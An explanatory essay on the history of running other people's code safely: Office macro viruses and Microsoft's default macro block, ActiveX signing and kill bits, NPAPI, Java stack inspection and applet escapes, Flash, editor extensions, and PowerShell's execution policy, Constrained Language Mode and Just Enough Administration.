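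Computerworld reported in 2014, while administrators were still dealing with Shellshock, that the Shill team was considering a Linux version. The project's website, Harvard's *Scripting with Least Privilege*, offers the source code and lists only FreeBSD as a supported system. No widely used operating system has made Shill its standard scripting language, and its known influence has been on other research. *Bounded Refinement Types* (2015) described a way to check a script's use of its privileges before running it, so that the script does not fail halfway through. *Fine-Grained, Language-Based Access Control for Database-Backed Applications* (2019) extended Shill's approach to databases with a related language, ShillDB.

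## Asking the reader for consent: office macros

Before running a Shill script, a user can read a contract that lists what the script may access. Microsoft Office asked people to decide whether to run macros for more than 20 years, but gave them no comparable list.

Office macros, most of which are written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), often automate repetitive work, such as building a monthly report from a spreadsheet. At a shell, the person who types a command usually also supplies the authority to carry it out, but a macro carries out the document author's instructions with the reader's authority. Someone who types `sh install.sh` at least knows they are starting a program, whereas someone who opens a Word file may only want to read it.

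The author also decides when the macro runs. It can start as soon as the reader opens the document, or it can replace an item in Office's menus. It can also launch other programs and connect to the network. Ducklin (2022), in *Office macro security*, points out that a macro can do almost anything an ordinary program file can do, and that few people would willingly accept a program file by email.

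### Concept and Melissa

The first macro virus, Concept, spread through Word files in late 1995. It did little except show that such a virus was possible, and according to *That didn't last!* (Ducklin, 2022), Microsoft called it a "prank macro". Macro viruses of that period used Word's global template, a file whose macros apply to every document. A virus copied itself from an infected document into the template, and from there into other documents the user opened.

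Melissa used email as well and spread much faster. According to an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC, 1999), the victim received a Word document by email, often from someone they knew. If they opened it and allowed macros to run, Melissa first lowered Word's macro security setting to stop it from prompting about macros again. It then sent an infected document to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read, and copied itself into the template. Later copies could travel in the victim's own documents and leak confidential text.

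The Melissa virus used features that Word offered to every macro, and it ran with the authority of the person who had opened the file. CERT/CC knew of no new vulnerability that it exploited. Reports began on Friday 26 March 1999, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers. CERT/CC (1999) reported that one site received 32,000 infected messages in 45 minutes.

### From a checkbox to a default block

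Word 97 had a checkbox called "Macro virus protection", which made Word warn the reader about any document containing macros and offer to disable them. Word 2000 replaced the checkbox with three security levels. On "Low", Word ran every macro, and on "Medium" it asked the reader. On "High", it ran only macros digitally signed by a source the reader had chosen to trust, and ignored the rest without asking.

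Later versions of Office opened documents with their macros switched off and showed a bar with an "Enable Content" button. One click ran the macros and marked the document as trusted, so Office did not ask about it again. Microsoft also added Protected View, a restricted, read-only window for files from risky sources. The reader had to leave Protected View before enabling macros in such a file.

Office identifies files from the internet by a label called the Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to browser downloads and email attachments. The label includes a number for the zone the file came from, such as 1 for an organisation's own network and 3 for the internet. Windows can keep the label only on disks formatted with NTFS, so a file saved to a memory stick that uses the older FAT32 format doesn't have one.

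Administrators could already use this label to block macros in files from the internet, but the setting was off by default. Home users and small businesses without an administrator had to find it and turn it on themselves. On 7 February 2022, *Helping users stay safe* (Kellie_msft, 2022), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that Office for Windows would block these macros by default. The new warning bar had a "Learn More" button in place of "Enable Content".

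Readers could still run a blocked macro by opening the file's properties in Windows and ticking "Unblock", which removes the label. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists other exceptions, including files in trusted folders, macros signed by a trusted publisher, and documents whose macros the reader had enabled before the change.

The block reached users of a preview version on 12 April, but Microsoft withdrew it in early July. The news came out when a Microsoft manager answered a user on a support forum, according to ITPro's *Microsoft confirms VBA macro backtrack is only "temporary"*. Microsoft then said it was responding to user feedback and that the withdrawal was temporary. Ducklin blames much of the trouble on cloud storage. Many organisations kept shared documents on services such as SharePoint and considered them internal, but Office treated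 them as files from the internet. One commenter on Microsoft's announcement, who ran a business making Excel reports, heard complaints from clients every day.

Microsoft resumed the block on 20 July with clearer instructions for files on SharePoint and network drives. The main release to ordinary users began on 27 July, and the release to businesses on the slowest update schedule followed in January 2023.

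### Is the reader's consent enough?

The case for leaving the decision to the reader assumes that Office asks before a macro runs, and that the reader understands the question and can judge the right answer. When all of this is true, as it can be when an accountant opens a familiar spreadsheet from a colleague, the choice is the reader's own. Microsoft could not know which macros a business needed, so it was sensible to ask someone who might know.

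Office usually prompted the reader before running macros. But once the reader allowed a macro to run, it could turn off later prompts, as Melissa did. Unpatched copies of Word 97 could also run macros from an infected template without any warning.

Readers may not have understood the question. The label "Enable Content" does not describe what a macro will do, and a reader could easily assume that the "content" was the document they wanted to see. Attackers encouraged this mistake by writing instructions in the document itself, with a believable reason for enabling macros and often an arrow pointing to the button. One click also gave the macro all of the reader's authority, which is much more than picking a file in a dialog box grants.

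People also pay less attention to warnings they have seen before. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning weakened the second time they saw it and kept falling with each repetition. Anyone who used macros at work would have seen the Office bar many times on harmless files.

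Readers who did understand the question had little to help them answer it. Someone who opened a Melissa document with macros disabled and checked Word's list of macros would have found nothing, because the code appeared only in the Visual Basic editor. The sender's name didn't help either, since the message often came from an acquaintance.

The best evidence on how people judge such messages comes from a 15-month experiment at a large company, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). The company sent 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails each, five with links to fake websites and three with attached files. The researchers counted entering a password on a fake site or enabling macros in an attachment as a dangerous action. Only about 4% of the emails led to a dangerous action, but 25% of employees took at least one during the experiment. These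 figures combine passwords and macros, so they do not show how often people enabled macros. Even so, a low failure rate per email is not very reassuring, because an attacker can send many emails and may need only one person to make a mistake.

The experiment also offers some support for warnings. Employees who saw no warning on the emails took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in a similar-sized group who saw a short warning. A third group, who saw a longer warning that gave reasons for suspicion, took 893, which was not significantly fewer than with the short one. Training did not help, as employees sent to a voluntary training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 among those who got no training.

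One likely reason warnings worked better here than in Office is that the company put them on emails it knew were simulated attacks. Office showed its bar on any document with macros, so the bar gave the reader no reason to think this document was more dangerous than the last one.

Even a well-informed reader can consent only on their own behalf. The Melissa virus also harmed the people in its victims' address books and the organisations whose mail servers it overloaded. When a macro installs ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, the employee who clicked may lose much less than the employer.

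By 2022, Microsoft had accepted that people were enabling malicious macros without knowing it. Readers can still consent under the default block, but they now have to find a setting outside the document, and an attacker has to talk them through several steps instead of one click.

### How attackers responded

Before the block, macros were one of the main ways attackers got into organisations. In early 2022 the security company Expel found that attackers had started with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files in 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022).

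Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%, and campaigns with shortcuts alone rose by 1,675%. Container files, such as disk images and RAR archives, hold other files, and a shortcut can start a program when opened.

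The numbers behind these percentages are fairly small. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives them as follows:

- **VBA macros:** from just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 to about 21 in June 2022.
- **Container files:** from about 70 campaigns to nearly 200.
- **Shortcuts:** from fewer than 10 campaigns to just over 70.

The rise in shortcuts looks so large because hardly anyone was using them at the start. An increase from 4 campaigns to 71 would be exactly 1,675%.

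Proofpoint, which sells email security, counted attack campaigns that its own researchers had analysed. Campaigns vary greatly in size, so the figures do not show how many people received or ran a malicious macro. A single group can also affect the totals. Proofpoint thinks the group behind the Emotet malware probably caused a jump in one type of macro in March 2022.

It is hard to credit the block itself with this decline, because Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, when only the preview version of Office had it. Sherrod DeGrippo, who led Proofpoint's threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers had started looking for alternatives when Microsoft announced its plans. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) notes that Microsoft had also disabled an older kind of Excel macro by default in January 2022. Proofpoint's 66% includes those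 macros.

Some attackers were changing methods before the February announcement. HP's security division saw attacks using Excel add-ins rise by 588% in the last quarter of 2021, according to *Cyberattacks via Excel add-ins jump nearly 600 percent* in the Journal of Accountancy. These add-ins needed only one click, compared with two for a macro in a downloaded file. The early decline probably reflects the January change and the appeal of easier methods, as well as Microsoft's two announcements.

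Data from 2023, when the block was in force across Microsoft's release channels, are better evidence that it worked. IBM's security researchers saw 93% fewer spam emails with malicious VBA documents than a year earlier, and almost none after late March. Proofpoint also found that macros had nearly disappeared from its data. Both companies sell security services, but they collect their data separately and their findings were similar. If macros had still worked well, some attackers would presumably have gone back to them.

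Many of those attackers moved to other methods. Windows put the Mark of the Web on a downloaded disk image but not on the document inside it, so Office showed the old "Enable Content" bar. Attackers could also put a shortcut or a program in the image instead of a document. Microsoft fixed part of this problem in November 2022, and major criminal groups then used disk images much less, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023). Shortcut use also peaked in 2022, and attackers turned to web pages and PDF files. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in a single month. The block seems to have made attackers work harder, but these figures show no sign that they gave up.

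### Macro policy in 2026

The default block is still in place in 2026. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in 2023 and Project in 2024, but it does not cover Office on Macs, phones or the web. Files that arrive through the OneDrive synchronisation program do not get the Mark of the Web, so the block may not apply to their macros. Microsoft has since also changed Office to disable ActiveX controls by default instead of asking the reader. These controls are another kind of program that documents can contain.

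Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) found that malware of any kind made up only 4–6% of email attacks with malicious attachments or similar files. Nearly all the rest tried to steal passwords, often with fake sign-in pages. Attackers still send Word files, but these often contain a QR code that leads to a website, so they don't need a macro.

Microsoft also describes a rise in "ClickFix" attacks, in which a fake error message or update notice persuades people to copy a command and run it themselves. As with macros, the attacker's instructions run with the victim's authority, but Office has no document to block.

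## Trusting the publisher: ActiveX, NPAPI, Java applets and Flash

On its "High" setting, Word 2000 ran a macro only if someone the user trusted had signed it. Microsoft had already tried this approach with browser plugins, add-on programs that let web pages do things 1990s browsers could not do alone, such as play video and run games. Users had to judge the company or person behind the code instead of the code itself.

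### What a signature proves

Code signing uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. A publisher proves its identity to a certificate authority such as VeriSign, which issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to its public key. To sign a program, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The user's browser can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the public key. If even one byte of the file has changed, the check fails.

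A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed this exact file, but not what the program will do. Microsoft's press release (1996) launching its signing system, Authenticode, quoted a software maker who was pleased that users could "feel confident about where the software came from". A month later, Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) acknowledged that Authenticode did not check for bugs or malicious intent. Microsoft expected quality to improve anyway, because users would know whom to hold responsible.

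*Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (CERT Coordination Center, 2000), the report of a meeting of twenty invited experts, compares a signature to the shrink-wrap on a box of software. The wrapping suggests that the box is genuine, but the program inside may still be bad. Users had to decide whether the publisher was both honest and competent. The experts would have preferred users to decide based on what the software could do, but they knew of no good way to do this with ActiveX.

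### ActiveX

ActiveX was Microsoft's system for software components, called controls, that web pages could use. If a page needed a control that the computer did not have, Internet Explorer could download and install it from an address given in the page. The control then stayed on the computer, where other pages and other users could run it too.

Most ActiveX controls were native code, which the processor runs directly, and they could do anything the user could. Authenticode only affected whether Internet Explorer downloaded a control. Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls by default, but users could choose to be asked about them ("Medium") or to accept everything ("Low"). Once a control was on the computer, Internet Explorer did not check its signature again, according to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*.

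In June 1996 a programmer named Fred McLain published a control called Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and turned off the computer. In August he signed it with a certificate VeriSign had issued to him as an individual. Microsoft and VeriSign accused him of breaking the publishers' pledge not to sign malicious code, and after several weeks VeriSign revoked his certificate. The revocation made little difference to people with Internet Explorer 3.0, which could not check whether a certificate had been revoked. Microsoft added the check in version 3.0.1.

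Supporters of ActiveX thought the incident showed that the system worked, since everyone knew McLain had signed the control and VeriSign had revoked his certificate. But McLain wanted people to notice, while an attacker who quietly copied files might have gone undetected for months. Accountability is useful only if the victim works out which program did the damage.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, gave a more alarming demonstration on television on 28 January 1997. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) describes how the club's ActiveX control looked for Quicken, a program that many people used for online banking. If the control found Quicken, it added a payment to the list of transfers waiting to be sent. It did not have to steal the user's banking codes, because the user would enter them to send the whole list.

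Brad Silverberg, a vice president at Microsoft, replied that Internet Explorer's default setting would have blocked the control because it was unsigned. The Chaos Computer Club's *Die Datenschleuder* (1997) reprinted his statement with answers from Fred Cohen, the virus researcher. Cohen pointed out that an attacker could obtain a certificate or steal a legitimate publisher's key, and that users might lower the setting for one control and never restore it. Silverberg was right about this control, but Exploder had already shown that a hostile author could sign a control.

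The name on a certificate was sometimes wrong. In January 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who did not work there. Windows would still have shown a warning before running anything signed with them, because users had to trust each certificate separately, even if the name was the same. Microsoft conceded that even a security-conscious user might have accepted one.

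By 2005 a signature could help an unwanted program reach the user. *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* (Edelman, 2005) explained that Internet Explorer offered to install a control only if its signature was valid. Distributors of unwanted software therefore bought certificates, mostly from VeriSign.

### "Safe for scripting" and kill bits

The CERT workshop considered deliberately malicious controls a smaller problem than attacks on legitimate ones. A web page could contain a script that called a control already installed on the computer. If the control could delete files, a hostile page might be able to make it delete the user's files, which would make the control a confused deputy.

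Microsoft's main safeguard was a mark called "safe for scripting". A developer who set it asserted that a control would do no harm whatever a script asked of it, in any order. Nobody had to verify this. Developers could also write code that decided at each check whether to report the control as safe. The workshop report notes that such a control could, for example, declare itself safe only on Tuesdays. An administrator had no reliable way to find that out.

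Developers often marked unsafe controls as safe. Office 2000's help system used a control that operated Office for the user to demonstrate features. Microsoft had marked it as safe, so a web page could use it to turn off Office's macro warnings and then run any code the attacker chose, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000). Another Microsoft control, also marked safe, let web pages create files, and a virus called KAK exploited it widely.

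One workshop participant compiled a list of known flaws in controls. Microsoft was the only maker named in 26 of the 35 main entries. Microsoft made many of the controls on every Windows computer, and researchers had good reason to study them, so the count doesn't mean that its programmers were worse than others. But it does show the weakness of deciding by publisher, because someone who accepted controls only from Microsoft, probably the easiest choice to defend, would still have had most of the controls on the list.

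A flawed control remained dangerous even after its publisher fixed it, because the old version still had a valid signature. An attacker could put that version on a website and offer it to people who trusted the publisher. Microsoft responded with the kill bit, a Windows registry setting that stopped Internet Explorer from loading a particular control. The kill bit still applied if someone reinstalled the control, and no other browser setting could override it.

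Kill bits worked, but Microsoft or an administrator first had to learn about each dangerous control, and there were many candidates. The participant who compiled the list also examined three computers and found 84 to 144 controls on each, with 46 to 66 of them marked "safe for scripting".

Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the browser that replaced Internet Explorer, but Office documents could still contain ActiveX controls. In 2025, Microsoft disabled these controls by default in the subscription versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio. Users can still turn them on in the settings.

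### NPAPI

Netscape's plugin interface, NPAPI, dates from 1995, and most other browsers adopted it. NPAPI plugins were also native code with the user's full authority, and for most of the interface's history they ran inside the browser's process. A faulty plugin could therefore crash the browser or corrupt its memory.

The user normally decided whether to install a plugin, and early versions of Netscape's browser could not check its signature. Once a plugin was installed, any web page could send data to it. A user who installed a video player to watch films on one site also made it available to every other site, including those that might send a file designed to exploit a bug in the player.

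Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) announced that Chrome would phase out NPAPI plugins. It credited them with bringing video and audio to the web, but called their 1990s design a leading cause of "hangs, crashes, security incidents, and code complexity". Phones did not support NPAPI, so many websites already had to work without it.

Chrome started blocking most NPAPI plugins in 2014. It temporarily exempted six that many people still used, including Java and Microsoft's Silverlight, according to Lifehacker Australia's *Chrome Will Ditch Its Plug-In Support In 2014*. Chrome removed NPAPI support completely in September 2015.

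Some applications still needed access that a web page could not have. For these, eWeek reported, Google let Chrome extensions exchange messages with an ordinary program on the user's computer. That program could still have the user's full authority, but it ran outside the browser and the user had to install it separately. The change reduced the number of programs a web page could reach without requiring every program to have less authority.

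### Java applets and stack inspection

Sun Microsystems designed Java so that people could run programs from strangers. Web pages could include small Java programs called applets. These ran in a virtual machine, a program that carried out their instructions and controlled their access to the computer. In the first version, applets could not access the user's files and could contact only the server they came from. Users did not need to trust an applet's author as long as the virtual machine enforced these limits.

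The limits on applets depended on Java's rules about data types and a component called the Security Manager. The type rules were meant to stop an applet from reading or changing arbitrary memory, so that it could open a file only through Java's standard library. Before opening the file, the library called the Security Manager, which could block the request.

When code tried to open a file, Java's Security Manager examined the whole chain of callers. Checking only the immediate caller was not enough, because applets often used the library indirectly, with one library routine calling another. The immediate caller might therefore be trusted code acting for an untrusted applet.

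A running program keeps a record of this chain, called the call stack. It has one entry, or frame, for each routine that has started but not finished. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, set out how the check worked in the Java systems of Netscape, Microsoft and Sun. Trusted code could "enable" a privilege, which put a flag on its own frame to show that it took responsibility for what followed. The check then went through the frames from newest to oldest and applied these rules:

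- If the policy does not allow that frame's code to use the resource, refuse access.
- If the frame has enabled the privilege, allow access and stop looking.
- If the frame has explicitly disabled the privilege, refuse access.
- Otherwise, move on to the next frame.

If the search reached the end of the stack without an answer, Netscape's version refused access, and the other two allowed it.

Suppose an applet asks the library for the local time. The library has to read its own time-zone file, although the applet may not read any files. The time routine enables the file-reading privilege and calls the file-opening routine, so the stack contains, from newest to oldest, the file-opening routine, the time routine, the applet and the code that started the applet. The check proceeds as follows:

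1. The file-opening routine belongs to the library, so the policy allows it to read files. It has not enabled the privilege, so the search continues.
2. The time routine also belongs to the library, and it has enabled the privilege. The check allows access and never reaches the applet.

When the time routine finishes, its frame disappears and the flag goes with it, so the applet cannot use the privilege afterwards.

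Suppose the applet calls the file-opening routine directly to open the user's diary. The search again passes the file-opening routine, but the next frame belongs to the applet. The policy does not allow applets to read files, so the system denies access. The applet cannot avoid this by enabling the privilege, because the system checks the same policy before setting the flag.

Stack inspection would probably have helped Tymshare's compiler, which could have enabled its special license only while writing statistics. If a customer then named the billing file for debugging output, the system would have refused the write. But the method relies on trusted routines to enable privileges carefully. The time routine is safe because its caller does not choose the file. If a library routine enabled the privilege and then opened whatever file an applet named, the check would allow it.

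### How applets escaped

Researchers soon found ways around Java's limits. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) describes several in Sun's HotJava browser and Netscape Navigator 2.0.

One flaw concerned the rule that an applet could contact only the server it came from. Netscape looked up the numerical addresses of that server and of the computer the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But an attacker could run the service that supplied the second list and make it return both the address of the attacker's server, which satisfied the check, and the address of a machine inside the victim's company. The applet could then attack that machine, even though the company's firewall protected it from outsiders. Dean and colleagues built an applet that did this, using an old flaw in a mail program.

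Another flaw involved class loaders, which find the code for each named part of a program. Applets were not supposed to create them, and the library code that set one up raised an error if an applet tried. The Java language did not let a program ignore this error, but the virtual machine accepted compiled code that did. An applet with its own class loader could make the same name mean different things in two parts of a program, and so defeat Java's memory protection. It could then change the Security Manager's data.

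David Hopwood found a third flaw, in how Java turned the names of code packages into file paths. If a name began with a slash, Java would load code from anywhere on the disk and treat it as trusted. The applet first had to get a file onto the disk, which it could do through Netscape's cache of downloaded files. The trusted code could then load native code, which ran with the user's full privileges.

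Dean and colleagues also criticised the design because programmers had to remember to call the Security Manager before every dangerous operation, and Java allowed the operation if they forgot.

The Chaos Computer Club distinguished between a "bug" in Java and a "bug by design" in ActiveX. An applet that read the user's files had broken a rule, which Sun could enforce again with a patch. A control that did the same was using authority Microsoft had intended it to have, so Microsoft could only block that control or change the design. The distinction matters when judging a system's future, but an unpatched Java flaw left its victim no better off than a hostile control did.

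Flaws also kept appearing in Java. In August 2012 attackers exploited library methods that checked only their immediate caller instead of the whole call stack. The attackers' applet had trusted library code call these methods, gave itself every permission and switched off the Security Manager. After attackers exploited another flaw in January 2013, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers. A year later Oracle, which had bought Sun, made Java block unsigned applets by default. Java had been designed so that users would not need to trust an applet's publisher, but Oracle now wanted applets to identify their publisher as well as run in the sandbox.

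### Why Java dropped the Security Manager

Oracle removed the applet plugin from its Java software in 2018 but kept the Security Manager. Since 1998, developers had also been able to use it to restrict ordinary Java applications, by writing a policy that listed what each part of a program could do. Few did, and *JEP 411* (2021) from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, proposed removing the Security Manager.

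The proposal's explanation is relevant to anyone writing a list of permissions. A developer who wanted to limit which files a program could read also had to list everything else it did, because the Security Manager refused anything the policy left out. The list had to include operations deep inside libraries that the developer had not written. An application that used a library usually needed the library's permissions as well as its own, unless the library's author had taken special care. Many developers gave up and granted every permission.

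Many server applications did much the same work every day, so they probably needed a fixed set of privileges. Their developers did not know which privileges those were, and Java lacked good tools for finding out.

Maintaining the Security Manager took a lot of work even though few people used it. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley counted over 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to enable their own privileges, as the time routine does. OpenJDK's developers had to review every change to these methods. The first version of Java had only eight packages of library code, so checking them all was more manageable.

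JEP 486 permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in March 2025. Mullan and Buckley recommend confining Java applications from outside, with containers or operating system sandboxes. They maintain Java and had an interest in reducing their work, but the reaction to earlier warnings supports their view that few people would miss the feature. Since version 17, Java had warned anyone who turned the Security Manager on, and they saw hardly any discussion of the warnings.

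### Flash

Adobe's Flash Player ran animations, games and video, and for years most computers had it. Flash files could contain programs, but the player limited what they could do. A file from one website could not freely read the user's disk, and it could not normally read data from another website unless that site allowed it.

The Flash player was a native plugin that ran with the user's full authority. It processed complicated files from any website and had many memory bugs. A file that exploited one of these bugs could take control of the player and escape the restrictions on Flash content. Flash was closer to Java than to ActiveX, because its content was meant to have little authority but ran inside a program that had a lot. Adobe's signature on the player showed that it was genuine, but not that it was free of these bugs.

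By 2012, browser makers and Adobe had put the Flash player itself in a sandbox in both Chrome and Firefox on Windows. An attacker who took over the player still had to escape the sandbox, which usually required a second flaw. In 2015 somebody leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software. The files revealed previously unknown flaws in Flash and another in Windows that could help an attacker escape the sandbox. Criminals were using the Flash flaws within days.

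In 2017 Adobe announced that it would retire Flash, because browsers could by then do most of what Flash did. It ended support on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content in the player from 12 January 2021. Browsers still run code from web pages in their own sandbox, as they did when the plugins were in use.

### Do editor extensions repeat the pattern?

Many programmers use Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft code editor that they can extend with add-ons from other developers. These extensions run with the editor's permissions, which normally cover everything the programmer's own account is allowed to do. An extension that changes the colours on the screen can also read the programmer's passwords and keys, and the programmer cannot give it fewer permissions.

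The safeguards are similar to those for ActiveX. Microsoft signs the extensions in its online store, and since early 2025 the editor has asked users whether they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. Microsoft also keeps a list of malicious extensions, which the editor removes automatically, much as kill bits blocked dangerous controls.

Microsoft scans extensions for malware before offering them, whereas anyone could put an ActiveX control on a website. A web page also cannot normally control an installed extension, so the attacks that did most to discredit "safe for scripting" are harder to repeat. But the editor usually updates extensions automatically, so a user who trusts a publisher today also accepts future code, which might come from someone who has bought the extension or stolen the publisher's account.

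In October 2025 the security company Koi Security reported malware called GlassWorm in extensions on Open VSX, a store for editors based on Visual Studio Code's source code. The malware stole programmers' login details, including some that attackers could use to publish malicious updates under a trusted name. Users who install add-ons for AI agents must likewise decide whether to trust the publisher with their authority.

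## Restricting the language or the commands: PowerShell and scripting runtimes

A publisher's signature on an extension doesn't limit what the extension can do. PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language Microsoft introduced in 2006, can also check signatures, and Microsoft later added ways to limit what people do once the shell is running. People often confuse the three controls. Execution policy determines which script files PowerShell loads, Constrained Language Mode removes parts of the language, and Just Enough Administration gives users a short list of commands instead of the whole shell.

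PowerShell scripts can run built-in commands, or cmdlets, such as `Restart-Service`. They can also use .NET, Microsoft's library for writing programs, so they can do almost anything an ordinary Windows program can. This made PowerShell popular with attackers as well as administrators, as Holmes acknowledged on behalf of its development team in *A Comparison of Shell and Scripting Language Security* (2017).

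### Execution policy

The main execution policies are:

- `Restricted` accepts typed commands but runs no script files.
- `AllSigned` runs only scripts signed by a publisher the user trusts, and this includes scripts the user wrote.
- `RemoteSigned` requires a signature only on scripts from the internet, which PowerShell recognises by the Mark of the Web.
- `Unrestricted` runs any script but warns about those from outside the local network.
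- `Bypass` runs any script without a warning.

If nobody has set a PowerShell execution policy, Windows desktops use `Restricted` and servers use `RemoteSigned`. A user who cannot run a script under `Restricted` can still open it in a text editor and paste the contents into PowerShell. Microsoft mentions this workaround and says the policy "isn't a security system that restricts user actions". It is meant to stop people from breaking their own rules by accident.

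Lee Holmes had explained the reasoning years earlier in Microsoft's *PowerShell's Security Guiding Principles* (2008). PowerShell trusts the computer's administrator, anything the user types and any script already running, but not a script from the internet or one that is merely in the current folder. The execution policy applies when someone tries to run a script that PowerShell does not yet trust. If the policy allows the script to run, the script can use the whole language. Holmes imagined a malicious script that altered PowerShell's internal data to send all the user's output to a secret server. He did not consider this a bug in PowerShell, because the user had declared the script safe by choosing that policy.

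Some administrators mistakenly thought `AllSigned` would prevent their users from running unapproved software. The first version of PowerShell encouraged this belief by storing the setting where only an administrator could change it. Holmes compared the policy to a seat belt, which people should keep on but can always take off. He listed 13 ways to bypass the policy, from typing the commands by hand to decompiling PowerShell and removing the check.

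Holmes also denied that the policy protects a computer from malware already running on it. Any program has the same capabilities as the user who runs it, so a malicious program can start PowerShell with `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass`. He argued that this option is not a security hole, since code that can use it already controls the machine.

An administrator can impose a policy on a whole organisation, and users then cannot override it with that option. But the policy only controls which files load. It can stop someone from accidentally running the wrong file in a downloads folder, but it doesn't stop ClickFix attacks, which persuade people to paste in a command.

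### Constrained Language Mode

A script written in the full PowerShell language can use any .NET type, which defines a kind of object and the operations it supports. It can also use COM objects, which are components that let one Windows program operate another, and it can compile new code while it runs with the `Add-Type` command. All three can give the script direct access to Windows' own functions.

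Constrained Language Mode blocks most of this. Scripts keep their variables, loops and functions, and they can still start other programs, but they can use only approved .NET types and three COM objects. Microsoft's *about_Language_Modes* lists the approved types, many of which are for simple data such as numbers, text and dates. Because Microsoft chose to list what is allowed, the mode also blocks harmless commands that use any other type. For example, `[System.Console]::WriteLine("Hello")` normally prints a greeting, but fails in this mode because `System.Console` is not on the list.

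The mode takes away very little of the user's authority over files. The cmdlets that come with Windows still have complete access to the system, so users can delete any file they could delete before. But they can no longer make PowerShell behave like an arbitrary program.

Anyone can put a PowerShell session into constrained language mode by changing one property. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017) demonstrates this but notes that it is not secure, because the user can open another session with the full language. Some administrators had tried to enforce the mode with an environment variable that Microsoft used for testing, but an attacker can change that too. The user could also run some other program instead of PowerShell.

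Constrained Language Mode protects a computer only if the operating system also checks every program against a list of approved software, a check Microsoft calls application control. Application control needs the mode too, because PowerShell comes with Windows and, like any approved interpreter, could otherwise easily be used to get around the list. When PowerShell detects application control, it enters the mode automatically, and users can no longer escape it by opening another session. The limits then apply even to administrators.

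Many legitimate administrative scripts need the full language, so an organisation can add them, or the certificate it uses to sign them, to its application control policy. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* explains that recent versions of PowerShell check each script with Windows before running it. Depending on the result, PowerShell runs the script in the full language or the constrained language, or blocks it.

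Approved and unapproved code can then run in the same session, and an approved script can become a confused deputy. For example, an approved module might contain a helper function that calls whatever .NET operation it is given. If the module makes that helper available to users, someone in a constrained session can use it to do what the mode is supposed to block. PowerShell has several rules to prevent this. A module has to name each function it makes available, so that it does not expose its helpers by accident. Text passed to `Invoke-Expression`, a command that runs text as code, always runs in the constrained language. These rules can't catch every mistake, so Microsoft tells organisations to review each module carefully before approving it.

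### The AppLocker failure in Windows 11

Microsoft has two application control systems. It prefers the newer one, App Control, and gives the older one, AppLocker, only security fixes. In 2025 the software company Patch My PC reported that AppLocker no longer restricted PowerShell scripts properly in Windows 11 24H2, released in 2024.

With AppLocker's script rules in force on 24H2, the testers typed two lines into PowerShell, one to display the language mode and the other to print a greeting. PowerShell displayed constrained mode and blocked the greeting. When the same user ran the same lines from a script, PowerShell displayed full language mode and printed the greeting. The previous version of Windows restricted the script correctly, and so did 24H2 after the testers replaced one of PowerShell's library files with the older copy.

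Patch My PC worked out a probable cause, partly by reverse engineering the code. PowerShell used to check for AppLocker by putting a test script in the user's temporary folder and seeing whether the rules would restrict it. In 24H2, PowerShell first called a newer Windows function that reports whether a script may run. If it reported that the script was allowed, PowerShell gave the script the full language without checking AppLocker. Microsoft's May 2025 update seems to have fixed the problem by making the function report that such scripts need restrictions. The test results do not depend on the reverse engineering.

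The failure shows how this kind of limit can disappear without any change to the administrators' rules. Windows and PowerShell began using different definitions of "allowed", and the scripts ran without any error. An administrator who typed a command to check the mode would have seen a result suggesting that all was well. If the mistake had instead restricted approved scripts, they would have stopped working, and people would probably have complained at once.

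### Just Enough Administration

Constrained Language Mode still leaves people with a shell, while Just Enough Administration (JEA) is for people who need to do only a few administrative tasks. Microsoft gives the example of staff who look after a company's DNS server, which translates names such as `example.com` into network addresses. The DNS software often runs on a domain controller, the machine that manages accounts for the whole organisation. To let the staff repair the DNS software, the company would ordinarily have to give them control of the entire machine and the organisation's accounts.

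With JEA, users connect to a special PowerShell session on the server. The session has no scripting language and starts with eight basic commands, for tasks such as getting help and leaving the session. Users can run nothing else unless an administrator has explicitly allowed it, according to Microsoft's *Define role capabilities for a JEA endpoint*.

Suppose an operator only needs to restart the DNS service. The administrator writes a role file containing these lines, adapted from an example in Microsoft's *JEA Role Capabilities*:

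```
VisibleCmdlets = @{
    Name       = 'Restart-Service'
    Parameters = @{ Name = 'Name'; ValidateSet = 'Dns' }
}
```

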